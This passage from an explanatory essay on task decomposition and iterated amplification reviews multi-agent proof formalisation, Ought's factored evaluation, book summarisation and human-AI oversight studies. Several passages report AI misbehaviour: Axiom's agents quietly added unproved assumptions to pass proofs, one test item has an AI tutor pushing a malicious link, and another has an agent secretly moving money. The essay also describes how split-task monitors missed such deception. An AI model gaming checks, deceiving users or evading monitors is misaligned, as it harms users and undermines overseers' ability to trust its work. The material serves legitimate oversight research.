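These figures are too pessimistic. A part that can't be split causes trouble only if X can't answer it directly and no other route avoids it. The case for pessimism is also weaker where people split only the evaluation, because X may then find the decisive idea on its own. In the chessboard example, a judge who couldn't have thought of the argument about colours could still check it in a minute.

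### Conflicting interests or missing information

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that Wentworth was drawing conclusions about copies from the failings of human institutions. Economists' explanations of why firms exist, or why monopolies are harmful, depend on people having different interests. Most of the inefficiencies in these models would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing, as copies of one person do. Coordination is also expensive for a company, while an idealised tree such as HCH has unlimited free labour for it.

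Wentworth thought missing information was at least as important as conflicting interests. He pointed to credit assignment, or working out which contributions made a result succeed or fail, which is hard even when nobody is trying to take credit for other people's work. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

A third participant offered an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, but they spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and meeting friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. After that, they negotiated much less. The price helped because only the person going out knew how much the outing was worth to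 them.

Dai agreed that prices can carry information like this, but said that work that is merely detailed and costly isn't necessarily a problem if labour is free. Dai also asked how experience with human institutions could show that credit assignment would remain a serious problem once nobody had a reason to distort it. (Dai was still sceptical of HCH as a whole, for several reasons.) Wentworth accepted one advantage of copies that another commenter raised. A company has to teach its way of working to every new employee, but developers can train a single model in an elaborate procedure and use it everywhere in the tree.

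The relay supports Wentworth's point about information, since the players lost much of their time to catching up even though they were volunteers with a common goal. Dai's reply works for HCH, where a thousand extra copies use no resources, but it helps less with a real system, where each additional question takes computation and adds another point where X could make a mistake.

Experiments with AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs, now provide evidence about actual copies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Some of that trouble may come from conflicting goals, since such peers can have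 goals of their own. Iterated amplification uses the arrangement that works better, since each copy receives a question and returns an answer.

### Models that do the splitting

In 2019 Ought tried to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that is very weak by current standards, to split questions. One set of questions required several facts from the web, such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system wrote subquestions, searched Google for the answers and combined them. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

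Another set of questions required numerical estimates, such as how many cells are in an adult frog of a particular tiny species. The person's split was to find the frog's volume, find the volume of one of its cells, and divide the first by the second. On questions it hadn't trained on, GPT-2's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time, and even that required a highly structured format. A split that differed from the human one could still have been good, so 15% may understate GPT-2's ability. Ought called both results weak initial evidence that training language models to split questions might be promising.

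Later models could split material without examples of how to do it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored a long text outside the model and let the model write code to search it, cut it into pieces and call copies of itself on the pieces. This worked on inputs up to about 100 times longer than the model could read at once. In one test, the model had to list every pair of entries in a long document that met a condition. GPT-5 alone scored below 0.1%, while the recursive version scored 58%. The task suits this method because copies can classify the entries separately and ordinary code can then form the pairs.

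The largest examples come from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. Dozens of Claude agents formalised the proof in 11 days, rewriting it in the programming language Lean so that a computer could check every step. The finished proof relies on 29,500 intermediate theorems.

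Their first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, a problem the relay players would have recognised. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed to let agents build on one another's results (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). It keeps a shared graph linking each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. Any agent can split a statement, and any other agent can look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on, using the graph much as the relay players used lists they kept by hand.

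People gave the agents only occasional high-level instructions, such as which major theorem to finish soon. The agents therefore found nearly all the smaller splits themselves, but they took their overall route from a simplified version of Wiles's proof that mathematicians had already written.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. A lead agent was told to split the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. The agents shared a general-purpose database where they could claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The team reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. It produced a third as much output as the first run, and its proof was one-seventh as long.

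Anthropic's staff still supplied a lot of structure. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results already proved in the first run. So the experiment shows that a model can organise and extend a split on a very large scale when people have chosen its top level.

Axiom Math, an AI company, took on an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents began with a plan from the staff. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published this plan, which contains 108 milestones,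 in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) that Axiom's staff divided the milestones into about 380 tasks, and that agents could delegate parts of their tasks to other agents. On 13 October, the team completed only one milestone task, though dozens of agents were still writing proofs. The remaining tasks contained many hidden unsolved problems, and the agents couldn't tell which of their proofs brought them closer to the goal. In response, Axiom split the work into smaller, clearer tasks and required agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the result they needed.

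Published mathematics didn't always provide a sound plan, either. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where it had to depart from the literature. The most serious was a false step in a 1986 argument, which left the project without a way to prove a theorem it needed. According to 机器之心, Axiom consulted two experts in the field, and the agents then constructed and proved a new result that provided another way. So people and agents together can repair a split after one of its parts fails.

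Formalising a known proof is still an easier test of the premise than solving a problem from scratch, because someone has already had the crucial ideas. Anthropic contrasts its Fermat project with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. But a new proof doesn't by itself show that it came from splitting the problem, because one model may have had the decisive idea in a single long attempt.

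### What a proof checker contributes

The mathematician Terence Tao predicted in 2014 that mathematicians, who usually worked alone or in teams of two or three, might one day work with hundreds of others and have computers check the results. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that proof checkers make this possible by letting people break a problem into small chunks, solve them one by one and put them back together, confident that every piece is correct.

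Suppose, for example, that the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One agent proves it for even n and another for odd n. A third agent proves that the two results together cover every case. Lean checks each proof separately, and none of the agents has to read the others' work. If the second agent never finishes, or nobody thought of odd numbers, the third proof won't pass.

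Like the click in Simon's safe, the checker confirms that each part is right, and it also checks how the parts fit together. It keeps the links between parts weak, because other agents need only a theorem's statement, however long the proof. It also lets strangers trust one another's work, because a mistake like the one that survived 41 relay players may leave a proof unfinished but can't become a false step in a finished one.

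Lean doesn't check whether a split is useful. An agent can divide a statement into two parts that are each harder than the original, and Lean will accept the division if the parts imply the whole. That is how Axiom's agents could keep producing valid proofs while the project made no progress.

The checker also doesn't test whether a statement is the one people wanted to prove. In the example above, an agent could quietly add the assumption that n is divisible by 4 and then give a valid proof. 机器之心 reports that early in the project, Axiom's agents repeatedly added unproved assumptions to the statements they were supposed to prove. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the agents had proved the same statement that appears in Lean's standard mathematical library.

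No such library contains a statement that one transit system design is better than another. H can still divide the comparison into usefulness, cost and risk, and a capable model could probably suggest a more thorough list, although its suggestions might reflect its own priorities. Someone then has to judge each answer and decide whether the answers together settle the choice, with no checker to catch a wrong answer or an omission from the list, such as construction noise.

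## Whether parts can be judged and rejoined without the whole

Without a proof checker, someone who compares two transit designs by reading separate answers has to hope that each answer means the same thing out of context and that the questions covered everything important.

Four experiments between 2020 and 2026 tested whether parts can be judged and rejoined without reference to the whole, using film reviews, novels, exam questions and transcripts of AI assistants. The researchers had answer keys or people who had read the whole text, so they could see what was lost when the task was split.

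### One step of an argument at a time

In January 2020 Ought published an experiment in factored evaluation in which each judge assessed one step of an argument. An expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false, and argued for it either way. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals using only quotations from the text.

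Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the argument had several steps. Some judges saw the claim with its supporting subclaims and estimated how likely the claim would be if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

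Ought collected 2,722 judgments and focused on 49 argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Depth-2 trees averaged about four steps.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
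| One step of a larger argument (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and accuracy is the share of all claims that the method classified correctly. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51 on the 49 trees. Ought cared most about precision because it considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one.

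These figures are close to a best case, because Ought saw the data before choosing how to combine the judges' estimates for a step and how high the combined estimate had to be for the step to pass. The depth-2 figures come from taking almost the lowest estimate and requiring only 23%. Taking the 25th percentile and requiring 50% lowers accuracy to 0.59 and precision to 0.60. Taking the median and requiring 75% lowers accuracy to 0.55.

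The claims may also have been unusually easy to split. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some judges also saw several steps of the same tree, although Ought excluded judgments when judges reported that this had affected them. The experiment therefore gives modest evidence that judging step by step works better than guessing, and no clear evidence that two levels work better than one.

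### Quotations without their context

The individual mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it by quoting the review's phrases "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who saw only these quotations had good reason to accept the claim. But the reviewer used "kids" and "brats" to mean immature adults in their twenties, and one of the group was a college graduate.

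The expert who wrote the rebuttals knew this but had trouble showing it. Judges could see only 200 characters of rebuttal, while the evidence about the activists' age was scattered through the review, and a review could run to about 5,000 characters. Ought describes such cases with two probabilities. If S is the false claim, q is a quotation and t is the full text, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

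Converting these to odds shows why a short rebuttal may not be enough. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the claim, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the rest of the review has to cut the odds by a factor of 13.5. If five independent remarks contribute equally, each cuts the odds by a factor of about 1.7. A judge who sees only one of them goes from 60% to 47% and still finds the claim about as likely as not.

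Scattered evidence also led judges to reject true claims. One film review describes how Ruth meets an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her novel. No single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. With the 25th-percentile setting, the method rejected 12 true claims, and in six of them the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12.

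Ought suggested using larger trees and letting rebuttals make new claims. In the activist example, the second expert could then have claimed that the activists were adults and cited the remark about college as support. That would probably fix the mistake, but only because the expert had read the whole review and knew which claim to make. When a task is too large for one person, nobody has read the whole, so someone working on another part would have to find the conflict.

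### Gaps that no sentence shows

Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that the method accepted under the same setting. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The argument had four subclaims:

- the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history;
- the reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism;
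- the reviewer describes its politically charged reception;
- the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four are relevant, but none of them shows that the reviewer was excited about the politics. The reviewer was instead glad that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the missing link in the argument, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no sentence in the review describes it.

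The judge who saw the claim and all four subclaims had enough information to notice the gap, but had to think about what was missing as well as whether the subclaims sounded convincing. A judge who saw only one subclaim could not have noticed it.

Some questions about absence split well. To establish that no log file contains a suspicious line, people can check the files separately and report what they find. Their reports settle the question if they checked every file. Someone reading one log can't tell that another is missing from the list, so whoever splits the task has to check that the list is complete.

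### Summaries of summaries

Ought's arguments had at most two levels, but a book summary can require several. OpenAI's project on summarising novels, described in *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), tested ways to train models on tasks that people find hard or slow to evaluate. The underlying study, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, but the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

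A fixed program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

| Level | What the model summarised | Maximum length of each summary |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 sections | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| About 20 groups of sections | 10 to 13 section summaries | 192 tokens |
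| Higher levels | Usually up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens |

The model's input also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. When it summarised pages 5 and 6, for example, the input could include its summaries of pages 1 to 4. The input never included anything from later in the book.

People first wrote summaries for the summariser to imitate, then compared pairs of its own summaries. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and penalised the summariser if it drifted too far from its starting behaviour. Training began with sections near the start of each book, then added the first step of combining summaries, and finally used the whole tree.

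This saved people a lot of time. Reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours on average and writing a summary took another hour, which together was more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

The drawback was that people judged each summary only against the text the model had just received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a judge could confirm that a summary matched its input but not that it matched the book. Each summary also received its own reward, none of which passed to other parts of the tree. A section summary that kept a small clue therefore got no extra reward when the clue solved the murder 300 pages later.

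Wu and colleagues' final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, too late to appear in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, scores that some human summaries also got. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

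The whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any individual level did when people judged those against the text they directly summarized. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated from one level to the next.

The model lost some information when it combined summaries. In a separate test, another model answered questions about stories using only the summaries. Its answers scored 18.5 for overlap with the correct answers when it had the final summary, and 21.0 when it had the longer set of summaries from one level below. A shorter text always leaves something out, so this loss doesn't show that splitting did worse than summarising the book directly would have.

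Three examples show more specifically what splitting can lose:

- In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.
- A detail in a mystery may look trivial until a later chapter reveals why it matters. By then, the summary of the earlier chapter may have left it out.
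- Love or resentment may build through many small moments, none of them important enough for its own chapter's summary.

Summarising a novel section by section, then summarising those summaries, can remove a major theme. Suppose half of a novel's 200 sections each contain one sentence that hints at a character's resentment, and every section also contains five more important events. If each section summary keeps only the five events, the summaries passed to the next level contain none of the hints. Every summariser has made a sensible choice for their own section, but the final summary omits a theme that appears in half the book.

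The summaries could also include a detail but leave out why it mattered. For Barack Obama's memoir, the top-rated summary from a model trained only by imitation includes "He introduces Laura" and the fact that Laura has advanced breast cancer. It doesn't include who Laura is or what her illness has to do with the book. The models' summaries often read like lists of events.

These ratings are out of date because language models are no longer limited to 2,048 tokens. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a run in which Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model from 2026, was given whole long stories and could take in up to 262,144 tokens. That is 128 times GPT-3's limit and more than twice the length of an average book in the 2021 study (about 200 sections of 600 tokens). A model that can read the whole chapter can use the surrounding scene to tell an invitation to dance from a proposal.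 The model itself still has to work in pieces only when the collection of text is much larger.

The person judging the summary still can't read a novel in a few minutes. Wu and colleagues would have preferred judges to rate each summary against the book, using the lower-level summaries as a guide and consulting the original text when something seemed confused or contradictory. They decided against this partly because the models could take in only a limited amount of text, and partly because it would have made the judges' work harder. Even with access to the book, a judge could check a marriage proposal that seemed strange but might not think to check one that seemed plausible.

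### When the split leaves out the question

In the book study, every part had the same purpose as the whole, which was to summarise a text. When a model has to invent different subquestions for each task, it can also lose track of the purpose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a method in which a model split questions and people helped with the parts it was unsure about:

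1. GPT-5-mini divided a question into subtasks, answered each one, and gave its confidence from 0 to 1.
2. People supplied answers to the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8.
3. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final answer.

On average, the model split a question into about nine subtasks and sent one in five of them to people. These were online workers who had experience evaluating AI but weren't experts in the subjects. Xu and colleagues compared the results on 122 questions where the model had been least confident, using the majority answer from several people.

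| Kind of question | Number of questions | Correct: people alone | Correct: model alone | Correct: split between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a long story | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard exam questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Searching for facts | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
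| All questions | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

The split method was more accurate than people working alone by 25 percentage points on reading, 18 on the hard exam questions and 10 on fact search, but less accurate by 41.7 points on GPQA. The gains on the exam and on fact search were only two questions each. Leaving out deception, the split method answered 36 of 105 questions correctly, people alone answered 34 and the model alone answered 32. These totals are too close to show a difference.

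The reading result is weak evidence about whether people can judge parts, because the model sent them only 0.5% of the subtasks. The model scored the same with splitting as without it. Fact search is a better test, since nearly half the subtasks went to people. Many of those questions were chains of look-ups, in which one person finds a name or a date and another can use it without knowing how the first found it. The permutation puzzle worked in much the same way.

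GPQA questions often require combining several kinds of evidence. Identifying a molecule, for instance, may require both measurements of how its atoms respond to a magnetic field and facts about its symmetry. If one subtask returns the molecule that best fits the measurements and another returns the one that best fits the symmetry, both may miss the molecule that fits all the evidence. Each subtask would have to return every plausible candidate, which makes the messages between subtasks much longer. The only GPQA question that the split method answered correctly involved a chemical synthesis whose steps had a natural order.

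Lack of expertise probably also contributed to the GPQA result. On some of these questions, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence and sent none to people, but its final answer was wrong. The comparison may exaggerate the fall, because the correct option always came first and people working alone could have favoured it.

The model failed some of the reasoning puzzles because its split left out the decisive step. In a logic puzzle, it translated each character's statements into formal notation with full confidence, but created no subtask for working out which statements could be true together. It left that to the final step, where nobody could help. A person checking the translations one by one would have found no errors.

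Splitting the task failed more completely on the deception questions. People read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and decided whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds, which plants to use as ground cover and how to keep cats away. None of the subtasks was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

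In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently, and sent none to people. When an assistant promoted a false claim, the model's subtasks included checking the claim, but the two that the model sent to people were about sources and other possible motives, not directly about whether the assistant was being deceptive.

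Xu and colleagues report in their introduction that the method made no difference to accuracy on deception, but their detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero across all 17 questions. Each question had a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would get all 17 wrong only about once in 131,000 attempts. The failure was therefore probably systematic. They conclude that the model had split the subject of the conversation into parts and dropped the question about the assistant's behaviour.

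In the original 2018 proposal, H chooses the subquestions after reading the main question and then writes the final answer, but in this experiment a model did both. People saw the original question but had no subtask in which to report that the tutor seemed suspicious. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when developers have a model split the task, as they often do now, but it doesn't show that a trained person would make the same mistake.

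It is also unclear how independent the human answers were of the model's. Xu and colleagues describe an interface that showed the model's proposed answer to each subtask, but elsewhere they write that people answered the subtasks without seeing them. This matters because, in the same study, people who saw the model's two most likely answers to a whole question adopted one of them 61% of the time when the model was wrong.

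### Keeping the objective in view

A team with several of the same members tried to fix these problems in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026. In the revised method, the model states the overall objective before splitting the task and explains how each subtask relates to it. The model answers each subtask several times and measures its confidence by how often the answers agree. When confidence is high, it fills in the answer for the person to accept or edit. The person answers the rest, and the model can further split any subtasks that remain unresolved. The person then reviews the final answer.

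On 106 records of AI agents that might have been carrying out sabotage, people using this method were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 61% for people working alone. In the earlier experiment, the split method got all six questions of this kind wrong. Stating the objective probably helped, but the team also used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and didn't restrict the test to questions where the model was unsure. People using Gemini's help did no better than Gemini alone, which also scored 71.7%.

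Across all 3,957 questions, the majority answer of three people was correct 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with the split method. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that it got wrong.

Gemini was right on about 635 out of every 1,000 questions. An 11.5-point rise on those gives 73 more correct answers, while a 14.4-point fall on the other 365 loses about 53. The net gain is 20 correct answers per 1,000, or two points overall. That is an improvement for someone who wants a better score on this test, but people caught only about 80 of the model's mistakes instead of 132, which is a loss for someone who relies on them to catch those mistakes.

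The filled-in answers are a likely reason for the fall. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person to answer, so people were mostly reviewing the model's work. A similar fall, from 36.7% to 20.6%, occurred with a method that didn't split the questions and instead showed people three possible answers from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that seeing a model's answers contributed more to the fall than dividing the task did.

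One example compared two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of film and television. All three people working alone preferred the first reply, which matched the recorded preference. The three people using the split method were told that the second reply was more empathetic, that the two replies shared much of their text, and that the second was better overall. All three chose the second. The last "subtask" was the original question with the model's answer attached, so the method looked like a careful comparison but did not divide the decision.

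In another example, parts that looked correct led to wrong answers. The question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of musician and 60 years after a film producer, but named neither. The model had correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn when working alone. The split method showed three people subquestions instead of that answer, and each person received a different starting fact. One was told that Ole Palsbo was born in 1909, which implied a director born in 1969, and answered Thomas Vinterberg. The other two reached two other wrong directors. The birth years had to fit together, so fixing one too early led to wrong answers.

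The comparison between people with and without help doesn't establish that the method caused these changes. The team recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and there is no record that it assigned them at random. The groups may have differed in skill or effort, and most instructions didn't specify whether participants could search the web.

The team also found faults in its data that show how easily such comparisons can go wrong. On the questions about cultures, its software initially discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working alone, because those answers were in a slightly different format, but only 0.08% of the answers from people using the split method. Before the team corrected this error, it accounted for most of the split method's apparent advantage on those questions.

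The fall in corrections is nevertheless large, and it is consistent with how the interface worked. If people accept mistakes the model filled in, training on their judgments can reward a system for repeating those mistakes, even though a person reviewed every answer. People using the split method recognised 84.9% of unsafe detailed plans for a household robot, compared with 89.7% for people working alone.

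People's judgment might stay more independent if the model showed them the evidence it found without its own conclusion, or if they recorded their own answer before seeing the model's. In an earlier fact-checking experiment, showing only the evidence led people to rely on the model more appropriately. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* recommends testing both changes on questions where the model is confident but wrong, because a method that sends people only the parts the model is uncertain about may never ask them about those questions.

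## Whether errors stay small as the parts multiply

People and models both make occasional mistakes on questions they usually get right, and a large tree of questions gives them many chances to do so. Suppose the final answer is right only if every part is right, and each part independently goes wrong with probability e. With n parts, the chance of success is

(1 − e)^n

Splitting each question into three, five levels deep, produces 243 questions at the bottom. If X gets 1% of these wrong, the whole tree succeeds only about 9% of the time, compared with 78% if X gets 0.1% wrong.

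Voting can also reduce errors. If three copies of X answer each question and the majority answer is used, the vote fails only when at least two copies are wrong. This happens with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 0.03% when e is 1%. The tree then succeeds about 93% of the time but takes three times the work.

### When copies make the same mistake

The 93% figure assumes that the copies' errors are independent. But copies of one model had the same training, so when one gets a question wrong, the others are likely to get it wrong too. For example, if X never encountered a certain kind of network attack in training, all three copies may miss it.

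Suppose every copy gives the same wrong answer on half a percent of questions, and random slips account for the other half percent. Voting removes nearly all the slips but none of the shared mistakes, so the 243-question tree succeeds only 29% of the time. Even a thousand copies voting on each question would raise that to no more than 30%.

Voting increases the error rate on questions that X usually gets wrong. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, the majority of three copies gives that answer 65% of the time. With very many copies, the majority is almost always wrong.

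### Reliability amplification

If a composite uses ten copies that each have a 1% chance of behaving badly, and one bad copy is enough to ruin the result, the composite fails almost 10% of the time. Repeating amplification multiplies the risk again. To counter this, Christiano proposed in 2016 to alternate amplification with reliability amplification, which combines several copies into a group that fails less often than any one of them.

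In the simplest version, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks one of the most popular. If one copy is bad and the other two can recognise good answers, the bad proposal loses.

At best, the vote reduces the failure rate to roughly three times its square, which can more than offset the increase from amplification if the rate starts low enough. Suppose each round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten. A rate of 0.1% rises to 1%, and the vote cuts it to 0.03%, so the system ends the round more reliable than it began. But a rate of 1% rises to 10%, and the vote cuts it only to about 3%, which grows to about 19% after another round.

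Engineers use similar votes to protect computers from faults, but Christiano pointed out three extra difficulties here:

- A sum has one right answer, whereas a question about transit policy may have many good ones. If copies choose at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and can't agree on which are good, no vote can get the failure rate below 1%.
- The copies need roughly equal abilities. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could persuade them to approve a subtly harmful answer.
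- Time that the copies spend criticising each other's proposals is time they can't spend on the question, so the group may be more reliable but less capable.

Christiano thought that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful system out of weak ones.

The proposal deals with random failures. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of a person who feels an urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. In a large group of such people, two are very unlikely to feel that urge at once. Failures triggered by the situation are a separate problem, because a question that makes one copy fail may make every copy in the vote fail.

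### What each round of copying adds

X also makes mistakes when it imitates the composite. Suppose this copying adds a 0.1% chance of error at every level, and each answer depends on two answers from the level below. If e_d is the error rate at level d and c is the copying error, then

e_d ≤ 2e_(d−1) + c

The lowest level does not need X, so its error rate is c. After d levels, the error rate is at most (2^d − 1)c.

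| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible error rate | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.1% | 6.3% |

The real error rate may be lower, since both earlier answers may be wrong on the same question, and a wrong answer doesn't always change the result. But after ten levels the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it is no longer useful. Making the copying ten times more accurate would allow only about three more levels for the same final error.

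Christiano and colleagues' permutation experiment shows both kinds of loss. X was always less accurate than the composite it imitated. At each level, the composite was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because it needed several correct answers from X. For 2nd and 3rd powers, which don't depend on X, the composite quickly reached almost perfect accuracy. The losses stayed small, but the experiment covered only five levels.

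X's accuracy also fell each time the researchers made the puzzles larger and then recovered as training went on. The splitting programs could catch some errors. For example, if X named a first point that wasn't next to the starting point, the shortest-path program returned a question mark instead of an answer. A person could reject contradictory answers in the same way, but wouldn't notice a wrong answer that was consistent with the others.

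### Questions that training rarely covers

The copying error is an average over the questions in X's training, and a tree may contain a different mix of questions. Suppose one kind of subquestion makes up 0.1% of the training questions and X gets all of them wrong. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average error, but if every tree's final answer depends on one such subquestion, every final answer is wrong.

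The 2018 researchers chose their training questions to avoid this. They gave equal weight to the five bands of powers, so 20% of the questions were about 2nd and 3rd powers, on which all the others depend. If they had drawn powers evenly from 2 to 63, only 3% of the questions would have been about 2nd and 3rd powers, and more than half would have been about 32nd powers or higher. In the wildcard puzzle, they similarly chose the number of gaps first, so that simple patterns came up as often as complicated ones.

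Christiano and colleagues add that the mix of questions determines how X divides its limited capacity. For a real task, the mix would have to be adjusted continually, because a better X may lead H to ask questions that earlier training never covered.

### A million steps without a mistake

Splitting can make errors much easier to control if the task is the right kind. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 0.1% of its moves wrong has about a 1 in 10^456 chance of getting them all right.

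The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

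1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of 0.1% per vote and independent errors, the formula gives these chances of completing the puzzle:

| Lead required | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | About 1 in 10^456 |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At this error rate, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of about four.

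The voting works because the parts are small. If each call had made 10,000 moves instead of one, only about one attempt in 22,000 would have had every move right, and the system would have needed an enormous number of attempts to find several that agreed.

The model's errors were not entirely independent. If they had been, an error rate of 0.1% would have made the first two votes both wrong on about one of the million moves. This happened on considerably more moves when the system accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model had become confused and kept repeating the same reasoning. The researchers therefore discarded answers that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the format rules, which removed many of the correlated errors. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

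Several features of the puzzle made this result possible:

- The prompt contained a strategy that determined every move, so the model never had to find a split.
- The position of the disks tells the next call everything it needs to know about the past.
- Each move has one right answer, so the system could count votes by looking for exact matches.
- The researchers knew the right answer at every step, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves and choose the lead from it.

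A comparison of transit designs has none of these features. Two sound assessments of construction risk will rarely use the same words, and people who judge the same evidence can disagree, as Ought's judges did. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from coming up with the ideas for it, and say that their experiment tested only the first. In a preliminary trial, they had agents propose ways to split a problem and other agents vote on the proposals. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, another task with exact answers.

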